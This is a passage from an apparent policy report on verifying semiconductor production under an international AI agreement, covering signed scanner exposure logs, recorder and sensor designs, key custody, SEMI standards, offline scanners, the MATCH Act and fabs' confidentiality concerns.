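A valid signature shows that a particular device signed the data, assuming nobody has stolen its key, but not that the device's sensors measured what really happened. If the controllers at Natanz had signed their pressure readings after Stuxnet replaced them with looped recordings, every false reading would have had a valid signature. A false reticle identifier or product name would also have a valid signature if the scanner signed it.

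If the scanner's software never reports a lot to the chip, the chip gives the next lot the next number, and the chain shows no gap. One remedy is to include the light source's running pulse total in every record. If the total rises by two million between records 502 and 503, instead of the usual million or so for a lot, the laser fired enough pulses for an extra lot. This only helps if the recorder gets the pulse total from a reliable source.

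### Three recorder designs

The vendor could build signing into the scanner's own controller, which could protect the most detail, down to the dose error of each field. Speed shouldn't be a problem. An immersion scanner running at 275 wafers an hour finishes one every 13 seconds, and the controller could hash the data from all of a wafer's fields together, so the signing chip would need to produce only one signature per wafer.

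Changing the controller is riskier. SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* (2026), a blog post by a director at an equipment-software company, warns that a patch that is harmless on an office computer may affect a production tool's timing or process stability. A fab would want to test the new software on one scanner before installing it on the rest. Some older scanners may have no security chip and no obvious place to add one.

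A separate recorder on the data link would require no changes to the scanner's software. A passive tap on the cable copies the messages between the scanner and the host, and the recorder signs and chains the copies. The tap can't send anything back, so a fault in the recorder wouldn't stop production. But the recorder receives only the reports that the fab's engineers have switched on, so the agreement would have to list which reports are required.

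HSMS has no authentication, which creates a worse weakness. A fab could connect the tapped cable to a program that imitates a scanner and run the real scanner over another cable. The recorder would then sign fake messages. To guard against this, inspectors would have to trace and seal the cable and compare the recorder's counts with physical evidence.

Encrypting messages on the fab's network would improve security but also make the tap useless. The recorder would then need its own connection to the scanner. EDA, the more detailed data interface described earlier, could provide one on newer machines. According to SEMI, EDA's E132 standard already requires a client program to prove its identity before communicating further.

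The third design counts exposures without using the scanner's software. On a DUV scanner, the sensor could be a light detector near the laser's beam path or a current sensor on the laser's power supply, which discharges at every pulse. The timing of the pulses would show where each field and wafer begins, as in Gigaphoton's monitoring system. Air absorbs EUV light, so a detector for it would have to go inside the vacuum chamber. It would be easier to put a sensor on the infrared laser that drives the EUV source.

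A fab would have to tamper with such a sensor physically, by moving it, shading it or feeding it a false signal. The sensor could count exposures, but it wouldn't record reticle names or wafer identifiers, so its data wouldn't show what the exposures were for. The risk to production depends on where the sensor is installed. A clamp around a power cable would barely interfere with the scanner, whereas a mirror in the beam would take light away from the wafer and might contaminate the optics.

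| Design | Who must be trusted | What the fab must retrofit | Risk to production | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in the scanner's controller | The vendor, the chip's maker and anyone who can change the software | New software on every scanner, and a security chip where there is none | Highest, because it changes the machine's own software | False data from the host or the sensors gets a valid signature |
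| Recorder on the data link | The recorder's maker, whoever inspects the cabling, and the scanner's software | A tap and a recorder for each scanner | Low with a passive tap | A program can imitate the scanner |
| Independent exposure sensor | The sensor's maker and installer | A sealed sensor on each light source | Low if it stays out of the beam | No product or wafer names |

For scanners already in fabs, the best choice is probably to combine the second and third designs. The recorder would supply names and the sensor a count, so a fab would have to falsify both consistently. Signing records in the controller makes more sense as a requirement for new models, because the vendor can test it before delivery.

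### How close such devices are to working

The International Atomic Energy Agency has used similar equipment for decades. It leaves cameras and radiation detectors in nuclear facilities, where they run for months without an inspector. The instruments authenticate their data cryptographically so that inspectors can detect later changes, and their housings are designed to reveal tampering. Inspectors also put seals on equipment and check the seals when they return. They read the data on site or, at some facilities, receive it remotely.

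This is a good precedent for the independent sensor, because the agency controls the instrument and its keys and doesn't depend on the plant's control software. It fits the link recorder less well, because the recorder signs data from someone else's machine. It is weakest for signing inside the controller, which asks much more of a fab than a camera on a wall does, because outsiders would influence the software of a production machine that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

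AI verification researchers have proposed nearly the same three designs for data centres. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe security features built into AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. They think built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but insecure chips might have to be replaced. Some external devices could be added to existing hardware.

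They also warn that many of these technologies have not been built or stress-tested, and that both the built-in and the external devices can probably be circumvented until research advances. Their open problems include tamper-proof enclosures, well-vetted public designs for secure hardware, and a way to check whether a finished chip matches its published design. A scanner recorder that two rival states trusted would also need all three.

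In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules on data centre computations, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes would require building special verification hardware and installing it in data centres.

A scanner recorder should be easier to build than some of that hardware. A network tap in an AI cluster has to handle the traffic between large numbers of chips, and someone must then work out what computation produced that traffic. By the earlier estimate, a busy scanner's exposure log grows by about 48 megabytes a day, and its entries already have defined meanings. But protecting the recorder from a determined state is just as hard as protecting the tap.

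### Who holds the keys

Anyone with a copy of a private key can forge records. A fab could do this to hide production, and a verifier could do it to accuse the fab of production that never happened. If ASML held a copy, a treaty between other states would depend on a Dutch company's honesty and computer security.

Nobody should have a copy of the private key that signs the scanner's records. The signing chip can generate its key pair in the presence of both the fab and the verifier and release only the public key, which they enter in a register next to the scanner's serial number. If they still suspect that the chip has a back door, each could supply its own chip, and a record would count only with both signatures. The verifier's chip would need only a hash of each record, so the fab wouldn't have to give it the exposure data.

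If a service engineer replaces the controller, the new chip has a new key, and its first record should contain the last hash from the old chip. Otherwise a fab could break a chip to replace an inconvenient log with a new one. If someone steals a key, the verifier can still rely on records covered by hashes it received before the theft, but must treat later records as doubtful.

Control over software updates matters as much as control over keys, because someone who can install software on the controller can make it send false data to the chip, even if the chip itself is secure. Ideally, the vendor would sign each update and the verifier would examine it before the fab installed it. But a fab can't leave a scanner idle for weeks while the verifier studies a fix. A workable compromise would let the fab install an urgent update immediately if the chip recorded the new software's hash in the log.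 The verifier could examine the update afterwards and treat the records as provisional until then.

Taiwan's certification scheme for fab equipment separates some of these roles. Under the Administration for Digital Industries and SEMI's *SEMI E187 Cybersecurity Specification for Fab Equipment Certification Scheme* (2026), accredited laboratories test equipment and separate certification bodies decide whether it passes. Nobody may decide on equipment they helped test within the past year, and the scheme's owners may not interfere in decisions. Certificates last three years. An international agreement could copy this separation, but it would need a much faster process for updates and laboratories acceptable to both sides, whereas this scheme's laboratories must be set up in Taiwan.

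Fabs already have a standard for reporting software versions. Under E191, which SEMI published in October 2024, equipment suppliers report the name, version and build of the operating system on each computer that connects to the factory network. PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Spring 2026 Update* (2026) describes a proposal to add running programs, open network ports and other details, though support is uncertain. A verifier would need the report to be an attestation from protected hardware, because altered software could otherwise report the old version number.

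### What SEMI E187 and E188 cover

SEMI's two main cybersecurity standards for fab equipment are designed to keep out attackers and malware, and don't seem to address a fab that alters its own data.

E187 sets minimum requirements for new equipment, covering operating systems, network security, protection of individual computers, and security monitoring (SEMI, 2022). It applies to computers that run Windows or Linux, but not to programmable logic controllers (small industrial computers that run machinery) or the devices connected to them through sensor networks, so it may not cover parts of a scanner close to its sensors. According to Lin (2025), in *Understanding the Relationship Between SEMI E187 and ISA/IEC 62443*, E187 also does not cover manufacturing execution systems. Those systems hold many of the records a verifier would want.

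SEMI E187 has 12 requirements, which 金田 (2025) set out for a Japanese government working group on semiconductors in *SEMI E187スタンダード 概要と実施例の紹介*. Six deal with vulnerabilities and malware. For example, the operating system must have at least a year of support left, and a scan must find no vulnerability with a severity score of 9.0 or more out of 10. Another requirement bans unencrypted transfer protocols such as FTP. The standard does not require physical protections.

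Under the last two requirements, authorised users must be able to read a log of security events, and each entry must give the type of event, a description, the user account and the time. The presentation's examples of such events are access control, changes to settings, and system errors. A verifier could use the log to see which account changed a scanner's clock, but it doesn't record the wafers exposed.

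E188 addresses malware introduced during delivery and service. According to SEMI (2022), it covers installation, upgrades, replacement of parts such as hard disks, and access through networks and removable media. It includes programmable logic controllers but excludes the factory's own host systems. Amano adds in *SEMI Publishes First Cybersecurity Standards* that suppliers must scan equipment and service devices for malware before shipping them. PDF Solutions reports that end users have withdrawn their support for E188, which puts the standard's future in doubt.

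Judging by these descriptions, neither standard requires a scanner to sign its production data or link its records. A scanner could meet all 12 requirements of E187 and still report 20 wafers for a lot of 25. The planned revision in SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2024) would add rules for managing changes to applications and graded security levels, but its stated scope doesn't mention signed production data either. A vendor could still offer signed exposure logs, so a verifier should ask ASML, Nikon and Canon whether each model and software version supports them.

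The proposed secure version of HSMS would come closer to meeting a verifier's needs by adding TLS, which would let the scanner and host confirm each other's identity and detect messages altered in transit. But TLS doesn't protect messages after they arrive. Both ends also share the keys that protect the connection, so the fab, which controls the host, could invent a message and claim that the scanner sent it.

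SEMI planned to approve even this limited change by February 2026, but its *Information & Control North America TC Chapter Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the first ballot failed. A second failed that spring over what PDF Solutions calls a minor procedural issue, although members broadly agreed on the technical direction. The committee is due to rule on its next round of ballots on 13–15 October 2026. Parties to an agreement who want signed exposure records would probably do better to specify the format themselves than to wait for a SEMI standard.

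## Fabs that work offline and scanners that stop reporting

A signed log is useful only if someone outside the fab receives it, and a scanner can probably keep exposing wafers long after its data stops arriving. To expose a lot, the scanner uses a job sent by the host and wafers and reticles supplied by the fab. The vendor's service link carries log files, remote sessions and software updates, none of which is a step in that process.

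### How long a scanner can run alone

The stepper described in RIT's manual doesn't need a host, because an operator can type in the lot and start the job. ASML also sold scanners for years before it began using the secureWISE network in 2005. The software in a newer scanner could check in with the vendor regularly and stop the machine if the check failed, but there seems to be no public description of such a feature.

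No public figure exists for how long a scanner lasts without vendor support, so a verifier has to estimate it from how quickly parts wear out. An immersion scanner's laser with Cymer's newer chamber needs service every 40 billion pulses, or about every ten months at a busy fab. Other parts may fail sooner, but a fab can stock spares, and some of ASML's DUV customers already install parts from other suppliers.

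EUV scanners depend more on their maker. ASML argues that they need constant servicing (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). Even so, their performance might decline gradually without it. By Chen's figure, the collector mirror loses 10% of its reflectivity over about 46 days of firing. At that rate, it would reflect about 43% as much light after a year of firing as it did originally. In the rough throughput model used earlier, an NXE:3400C would slow from 135 wafers an hour to about 70. Other parts of the light source would probably fail before then, so the machine is unlikely to last the year.

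The vendor's engineers can also service a scanner in person after it loses its data link, so a verifier can't tell from a week without reports whether the machine has stopped.

### Fabs that limit remote access

There is little public information about which fabs refuse remote access. A fab can use the secureWISE settings described earlier to restrict access without cutting it off, or it can leave a scanner unconnected. Vendors and fabs are used to moving files by hand, since SEMI's E188 standard has rules for removable media.

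| What the fab does | What ASML stops receiving | What a verifier could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses remote sessions but allows scheduled downloads | Screen views | Nearly all the routine data |
| Allows only diagnostic files | Exposure logs | Machine states and perhaps pulse counts |
| Connects only when a fault needs attention | Routine data between faults | Counter readings at each connection |
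| Never connects | Everything except what engineers collect on site | The fab's own records, and counters read during visits |

A fab may have ordinary reasons to keep a scanner offline, such as protecting recipes or keeping malware out. When the agreement begins, the verifier should record how each scanner is connected, because a scanner that has never been online is less suspicious than one that reported daily for two years and then stopped.

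### The 2026 dispute over EUV scanners in China

In 2026 the US government questioned whether ASML knew where all its EUV scanners were. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that the government believed one could be operating in China. Under US pressure, the Netherlands has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019. Bloomberg reported the talks in June, citing people familiar with them.

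ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any component, module or equipment specially designed for one. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, it also circulated a document in Washington titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". According to Bloomberg's account, which Jacobs relays in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*, the document lists 314 EUV systems in use and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. It also states that ASML can automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior ..." across the fleet, and that customers can't move the machines, which weigh about 180 tonnes each, without ASML's help.

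US officials, speaking anonymously, said they had evidence that ASML had shipped specialised transport equipment and other EUV-related components to Chinese customers. ASML denies this. The officials declined to provide records, citing the sensitivity of the information, and did not say they had proof of a working machine. The commerce department didn't answer when Bloomberg asked whether such proof existed. Gore-Langton notes that Washington had voiced the same suspicion before without producing evidence.

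The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that some people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". No public evidence supports it. Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, though some believed that components might have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 2 July that his government was not investigating the claim.

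ASML's claim, if true, would be valuable to a verifier. Exposure logs can't show that a country has no undeclared scanners, but a list of every EUV machine ever sold, with current locations, would come close to showing that for EUV scanners. An alarm on every lost connection would also make it hard for an owner to take a running machine offline unnoticed.

But the claim leaves out some of what a verifier would want to know. The 26 decommissioned machines presumably send no data, so ASML must be tracking them some other way. An alarm shows that contact has ended, but not whether the scanner is still exposing wafers. The document also covers only EUV machines, not the DUV scanners that SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips.

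No outside check of ASML's data is known. Visiting a random sample of machines would be a poor check, because inspectors would have to visit 323 of 340 machines to have a 95% chance of discovering that one was missing. It would take fewer visits to see all 26 decommissioned machines and have ASML show live data from the other 314 at a time the verifier chose. Inspectors could then visit a few of the 314 to confirm that the data came from the machine with the stated serial number.

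### Remote disabling as a reason to disconnect

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML had told Dutch officials it could remotely disable EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. The report did not establish that ASML could do the same to DUV scanners.

How such a shutdown works would matter to a verifier. If ASML has to send a command, an owner can block it by unplugging the link, and would be most tempted to do so in a crisis, when other countries would most want the data. If the scanner instead stops after too long without contact, disconnecting it would trigger the shutdown, so a scanner that stopped reporting would soon stop working. The public reports don't say whether ASML uses one of these designs or both.

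A Chinese fab could reasonably worry that the US government would press ASML to use such a power. The fab would have a motive to disconnect its scanners even if its declarations were honest, so a verifier shouldn't read every disconnection as an attempt to hide production. The verifier could collect its data separately from the service link. The recorder with a passive tap described in the previous section can't send commands to the scanner, so the owner could cut ASML's access and leave the verifier's in place.

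### The MATCH Act and DUV scanners in China

Telemetry could also end if a government forbids the vendor from servicing the machine. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML is still allowed to service tools in advanced Chinese fabs, but American toolmakers are not. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would restrict ASML too.

The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced on 2 April, would require a licence for all servicing of equipment at covered Chinese fabs, with a policy of refusing the licences. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before the United States imposed its own on their companies. The bill exempts existing fabs in China owned by companies based outside the countries it targets. The Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)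 Act* (2026), introduced on 13 April, also has a policy of refusal and a 150-day deadline.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The replacement text offered there, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), is milder but ambiguous. Servicing still requires a licence, but the operative clause no longer requires officials to refuse it. The definition of countrywide controls applies a presumption of denial to exports but only a licence requirement to servicing. However, a later clause has officials certify that they review servicing licences "under the same standard" as export licences, so a strict official could use it to refuse nearly every servicing application.

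The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed then agreed to keep it in the final package. Congress had not yet released or passed that package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland's unnamed sources said companies would need US permission to service restricted tools but would not face an outright ban.

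| | House bill as introduced | Text offered in committee | Final package, as reported in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing at covered fabs | Licence required, policy of refusal | Licence required, standard of review unclear | US permission required, no outright ban |
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days | About eight months |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Not reported |

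The eight-month figure comes from the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the act, says the version in the Senate's defence bill kept the 150-day deadline. Negotiators therefore seem to have chosen the House's longer period.

Both House texts define servicing as work done "whether in-person or remote", and their lists of examples include testing, diagnosing, troubleshooting and software updates. Neither list mentions collecting log files. ASML might therefore be allowed to keep receiving the files, but it would need a licence to use them to diagnose a fault. The telemetry could end even if it stayed legal, because ASML's lawyers might well advise it to stop collecting the files, and the fab would have little reason to send data to a company that no longer repaired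 its machines.

The Economist reports that China has denounced the bill and recently introduced rules that let it penalise foreign companies for complying with American export controls. ASML might then risk an American penalty if it kept the link open and a Chinese penalty if it closed it.

Many scanners could be affected. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. ASML's total for EUV machines is also 340, but that figure counts different machines. In the same article, a lithography veteran who writes under the name Lithos Graphein says he expects that a servicing ban would probably pass the tools to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company trying to enter the lithography business, which could hire ASML's local staff and mine the machines' data. The logs would still exist, but a company in the country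 that made the declaration would hold the second copy.

If an agreement relied on vendor telemetry, US officials could issue a standing licence for transferring verification data, separate from any licence for repairs and updates. Otherwise, US export controls could cut off evidence that US verifiers need.

### Scanners made in China

Chinese-made scanners would never report to a Western vendor. They also wouldn't appear in the delivery records of ASML, Nikon or Canon, so the verifier would need a register from the Chinese manufacturers and some way to check it, perhaps against purchases of lenses and lasers.

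This is a small problem so far. SMIC's 7 nm lines use imported immersion scanners, and there is no confirmation that fabs use the Shanghai manufacturer SMEE's immersion scanner in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Economist cites a Reuters report that former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in China in early 2025. It had not made working chips, which the government wanted by 2028. Most industry experts thought that target unrealistic and expected a fully functional machine to take perhaps a decade.

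But the share could grow, especially if the MATCH Act stops China from buying foreign machines. An agreement written today should therefore impose the same reporting duties on every scanner, whoever made it.

### What a 10-day gap could hide

Suppose one of the 12 immersion scanners in the hypothetical Fab F stops reporting for 10 days. At its normal rate of 3,000 passes a day, it could make 30,000 passes in that time, enough for about 556 finished wafers at 54 immersion passes each.

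The Hindustan Times reports a yield of about 40% for advanced chips made with older lithography tools. At that yield, 556 wafers with 63 large dies each would hold about 14,000 good dies. If all 12 scanners stopped reporting together, the corresponding totals would be about 6,700 wafers and 168,000 good dies, enough for roughly 76,000 two-die accelerators after packaging losses.

| Silent for 10 days | Passes | Equivalent wafers | Good dies |
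|---|---|---|---|
| One immersion scanner at its normal rate | 30,000 | 556 | 14,000 |
| One immersion scanner running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour | 66,000 | 1,222 | 31,000 |
| All 12 immersion scanners at their normal rate | 360,000 | 6,667 | 168,000 |
| One immersion scanner whose pulse counter rose by only 50 million | 1,220 | 23 | 570 |

In the last row, 30,000 passes at 41,000 pulses a wafer would add 1.23 billion pulses to the scanner's counter. If the counter has barely moved, the verifier can accept the fab's explanation that the scanner was broken, provided that nobody has reset or replaced the counter.

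More wafers could go unreported if an EUV scanner stopped sending data. At 2,000 passes a day and 15 passes per wafer, it could do the EUV work for 1,333 wafers in 10 days. The EUV scanner makes fewer passes, but each is a larger share of the wafer's EUV work.

None of these wafers could be started and finished within the gap. A wafer that takes 90 days to make receives only about six of its 54 immersion passes in any 10 days. The other 48 have to happen before or after the gap, on scanners that are reporting. To hide every pass, the fab would need about nine such gaps on all its scanners and would have to hold the secret wafers back between gaps.

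The fab could more easily use the gap to finish wafers that were nearly done. About 6,700 wafers in Fab F would normally receive their last immersion passes during those 10 days. The fab could finish them all but report 1,000 as scrapped, and the earlier logs would not contradict this. The verifier should therefore compare the scrap rate during a gap with the usual rate and ask to see the scrapped wafers.

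### Rules for gaps in data

An agreement should treat a broken link differently from a missing record. If the link fails but the scanner or recorder keeps storing its log, the verifier gets the data late. If neither stored the log, the verifier has only counters, wafer counts and the records of other machines as evidence.

The verifier can't inspect a fab after every lost connection. If each of the 340 or so DUV scanners in China lost its link for more than a day twice a year, there would be about 680 cases a year, or almost two a day. A graded rule like this one, whose thresholds are invented, would reserve inspections for the serious cases.

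| Gap on one scanner | What the fab must do | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Under 24 hours, with a complete local log | Send the stored data | Nothing more |
| 1 to 7 days, with a complete local log | Report the cause within a day, then send the data and counter readings | Compares the log with the counters |
| Over 7 days, or over 10 days in total in a quarter | Admit inspectors within a few days | Copies the log, reads the counters and counts unfinished wafers |
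| Any length, with local records missing | Admit inspectors and explain the loss | Does the same, and assumes full production until other evidence shows less |

The quarterly total matters because a fab could otherwise split a long gap into short ones. Sixty gaps of 23 hours would each stay under the 24-hour limit but add up to more than 57 days in a quarter.

The presumption of full production gives the fab a reason to keep its local log safe. Under a production cap, if one immersion scanner had no records for 10 days, 556 wafers would count against the fab's allowance. The fab could recover them by providing a track log or a credible pulse count. Without this presumption, a fab whose true log showed a violation would be better off losing it. The rule could still be unfair after a fire or a genuine disk failure, so the fab should be able to appeal.

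A busy scanner's exposure log takes up only about 18 gigabytes a year, so storing it locally is cheap. The agreement should require the fab to keep the log until the verifier confirms receipt, but it need not cover the raw sensor data, which is far larger.

If a fab never connects its scanners, inspectors would normally collect the data in person. The verifier would learn of a problem only at the next visit, so the interval between visits should be well under the time it takes to make a wafer. With monthly visits and a 90-day process, any wafer started after one visit should still be in the fab at the next, so inspectors can count it and look up its passes. Annual visits would leave time for several batches of secret wafers to be started, finished and taken off the site.

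Inspectors should also arrive soon after a long gap in reporting begins. The fab may be able to produce a convincing log later, but the pattern on each unfinished wafer is physical evidence of how many layers it has received. If the fab says its scanners were idle for 10 days but the wafers have gained six layers since the last recorded pass, the fab has made exposures that it didn't record.

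## What foundries and their customers would refuse to share

Even an honest fab would want to withhold much of its scanner data, because the entries that let a verifier count wafers would also help competitors, customers, investors and foreign governments.

### What each field would reveal

Pass counts show how busy a fab is. If Fab F's immersion scanners normally make 3,000 passes a day each and the log shows only 2,100, the fab has about 30% of its capacity to spare, which a customer could use to negotiate a lower price. Investors would want the counts too, to estimate sales. The invented EUV fab's 35,300 wafers a month would bring in about $706 million at the $20,000 a wafer that Epoch assumes for TSMC's 3 nm process. A drop in passes on the early layers would show up well before the company reported lower sales.

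Reticle identifiers split the total by product, even if nobody has matched them to product names. When a new mask set goes from a few lots to thousands of wafers a month, its product is probably approaching launch. An AI accelerator's wafer spends about three months in the fab, and the product goes on sale about ten weeks after that, so the log would show the increase roughly five months before launch. A competitor could use that time to change its own prices or launch date. A foreign government might care more about the customer's name, for instance if the customer is under sanctions.

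Knowing a foundry's dose settings could spare a competitor some experiments. In the rough throughput model used earlier, lowering the dose on an EUV layer from 60 to 45 mJ/cm² would raise an NXE:3400C's throughput from about 80 to about 100 wafers an hour. A competitor that learned 45 mJ/cm² was enough for a similar layer would know that this gain was possible and roughly how sensitive a photoresist it needed. Focus and illumination settings would help in the same way, though they are specific to a particular reticle and resist.

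Overlay corrections are harder to reuse because they compensate for distortions caused by one fab's machines and earlier process steps. But the errors that remain after correction show how well the fab controls its process, which would interest a customer choosing between foundries.

Rework rates are a rough sign of yield. If a fab repeats 8% of its passes on one layer and 2% on the others, it is having trouble with that layer. But fabs rework wafers before etching, so a fab that reworks readily may lose fewer chips than one that lets bad layers through. A customer or investor could easily misread a high rate, so even a well-run fab has a reason to hide it.

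This table ranks the data from least to most sensitive.

| Rank | Data | Who could use it | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scanner models and serial numbers | Competitors | The vendor already has the list |
| 2 | Running hours and repairs | Competitors, investors | ASML already receives much of this |
| 3 | Quarterly passes for a whole fab | Investors, customers | Some foundries publish utilisation or wafer shipments every quarter anyway |
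| 4 | Daily passes for each scanner | Investors, customers | Shows changes in demand before the company reports them |
| 5 | Sequence of layers on each wafer | Competitors | Teardowns reveal much of it once the chip is on sale |
| 6 | Overlay corrections and alignment data | Competitors, customers | Hard to reuse on other machines |
| 7 | Rework and aborted passes | Customers, investors | Suggests yield problems, especially on a new process |
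| 8 | Wafers per product, with the customer's name | Competitors, governments | Reveals launches, and the secret is partly the customer's |
| 9 | Dose, focus and illumination for each layer | Competitors | Stays useful for as long as the process is in production |

The order is a judgement, and the last two places are the most debatable. A launch date stops being secret at launch, while a process setting can help a competitor for years. A customer would probably put its own plans last.

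### The 2021 request for supply-chain data

The best evidence of how chipmakers react to such requests comes from the global chip shortage. In September 2021 the US Commerce Department asked chip companies around the world for data by 8 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021) contained 26 questions, 13 of them for chip producers and their suppliers and 13 for buyers. The producers' questions covered:

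- the process nodes they offered, and annual sales by type of chip for 2019 to 2021
- the products with the largest order backlogs, with the past month's sales and the place of manufacture
- each of those products' top three customers and their shares of its sales
- lead times and inventories in days, including unfinished products
- spare capacity and plans to expand

None of the questions covered yield or process settings, so the episode is good evidence of how chipmakers protect business data, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a request for exposure doses.

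Answering the U.S. request for supply chain data was voluntary, though Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might use the Defense Production Act to compel answers. SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021) reports that TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company would not hand over sensitive information, especially client data. Taiwan's economics ministry said its chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. An investor asked a Taiwanese court to stop TSMC from disclosing customer names. But Nikkei Asia's *TSMC Weighs Response to U.S. Call for Supply Chain Disclosures* (2021) reports that Kung Ming-hsin, a government minister on TSMC's board, thought the company could answer without exposing its clients' secrets.

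South Korean companies had similar worries. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) quotes an unnamed source who feared that a full leak would make it very easy for clients to play one chipmaker off against another. Memory makers had more to lose from leaked prices and inventories, because one memory design goes into many devices. An analyst added that giving the United States the names of Chinese customers carried geopolitical risks.

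The department let companies file a confidential version and a public one. TSMC filed two restricted documents and a public form, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). The public form gave each chip type's share of production and revenue for 2019 and 2020, but no customer names, inventories or bottlenecks. TSMC said its response disclosed no customer-specific information.

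Kim, Kim and Jung report in *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data* that Samsung marked its whole submission confidential and still left out customer data and inventory volumes. SK Hynix reportedly listed its inventories by use, such as computers, instead of by product. The Israeli foundry Tower described its customers' industries without naming the customers. ASE, a Taiwanese packaging company, left most of the public form blank and attached a confidential data sheet.

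Samsung said it had discussed these omissions with the department, and eeNews Analog reports that the South Korean government had coordinated the level and content of the submissions with Washington, so the omissions weren't simply defiance.

The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* describes the quantity and quality of the more than 150 responses as high, though officials were still pressing companies that had answered less fully or not at all. It also reports that buyers' median inventory of hard-to-get chips fell from 40 days in 2019 to under five in 2021.

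A median can still be useful when customer names and a few forms are missing. A check on production needs more complete and detailed data, because a single missing product could be the one the agreement limits. If a company reported its output by use, as SK Hynix did with its inventories, laptop processors and AI accelerators might both appear under "computers".

Chipmakers also worried about further requests. Analysts said the department could ask for more data, including sensitive information, according to KED Global's *US survey findings on chip shortage rattle global chipmakers* (2022). A fab asked for pass counts might reasonably expect a later request for recipes.

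### Why fabs would be wary of vendors and new devices

A recent Taiwanese case gives a better idea of how much process data is worth. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former employee of the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, to ten years in prison for using contacts at TSMC, his previous employer, to obtain its trade secrets. *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (Chan, 2026) reports that he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its bids to supply TSMC. The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million ($4.8 million). The company said that neither the court nor its own investigation had found any organisational involvement. In July Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by two former TSMC employees, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

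Tokyo Electron sells chipmaking machines and doesn't compete with TSMC, but TSMC's process data was useful for selling them. A foundry could therefore object to a verification scheme that sent more of its data to ASML, even if it trusted the verifier.

Vendors can also lose data. ASML disclosed in its *2022 Annual Report*, released in February 2023, that a former employee in China had taken data about its proprietary technology. Based on its initial findings, the company didn't consider the theft material to its business, but said that export-control rules might have been broken. It reported the theft to the authorities. The previous year it had accused a Beijing-based company of possibly stealing its trade secrets, according to the South China Morning Post.

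ASML described the stolen data as its own and didn't mention customers' logs. The case shows that an insider could get data out of ASML, but a leak of fab records would be stronger evidence. ASML does warn in its *2025 Annual Report* that a security breach could expose customers' confidential information. The verifier would face the same danger and would be an even more attractive target, because it might hold records from every major foundry.

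Another reason for fabs to be cautious is that anything connected to their machines could stop production. On the evening of 3 August 2018, a computer virus began disabling tools at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. According to TSMC (2018), staff had made a mistake while installing software for a new tool, and the virus spread once the tool was connected to the company's network. Two days later, TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected tools and expected the outbreak to reduce that quarter's revenue by about 3%, mostly through delays it could make up in the next quarter. It later put the loss at NT$2,596 million (US$85 million) and said its firewalls had failed to stop the spread.

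The virus didn't arrive over a remote service link or expose confidential information. The closest parallel in a verification scheme would be the recorder, a new device that outsiders want to connect to production machines. The passive tap described earlier would avoid most of this risk, but a recorder that needs a two-way connection would be harder to justify to a fab's managers.

### Legal limits on disclosure

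Customer contracts are the most immediate obstacle. Samsung said in 2021 that its contracts didn't allow it to disclose customer information, and Tower cited non-disclosure agreements, according to Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). Both had a strong argument because the request was voluntary. Confidentiality contracts commonly allow disclosures that the law requires, so the argument would be much weaker if each country in an international agreement wrote the reporting duty into its national law.

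Trade-secret law generally protects information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a fab gave its recipes to a verifier who had no duty of confidentiality, it might lose that protection. The agreement would have to impose that duty on the inspectors and specify who pays if they break it.

Taiwan's National Security Act, which carries criminal penalties, treats chipmaking processes more advanced than 14 nm as key national technology, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán impone penas de hasta 10 años de cárcel* (2026). Most AI chips are made with such processes. An engineer who sent detailed process records to a foreign inspectorate without permission might therefore risk prosecution, so Taiwan would need to authorise the transfer explicitly.

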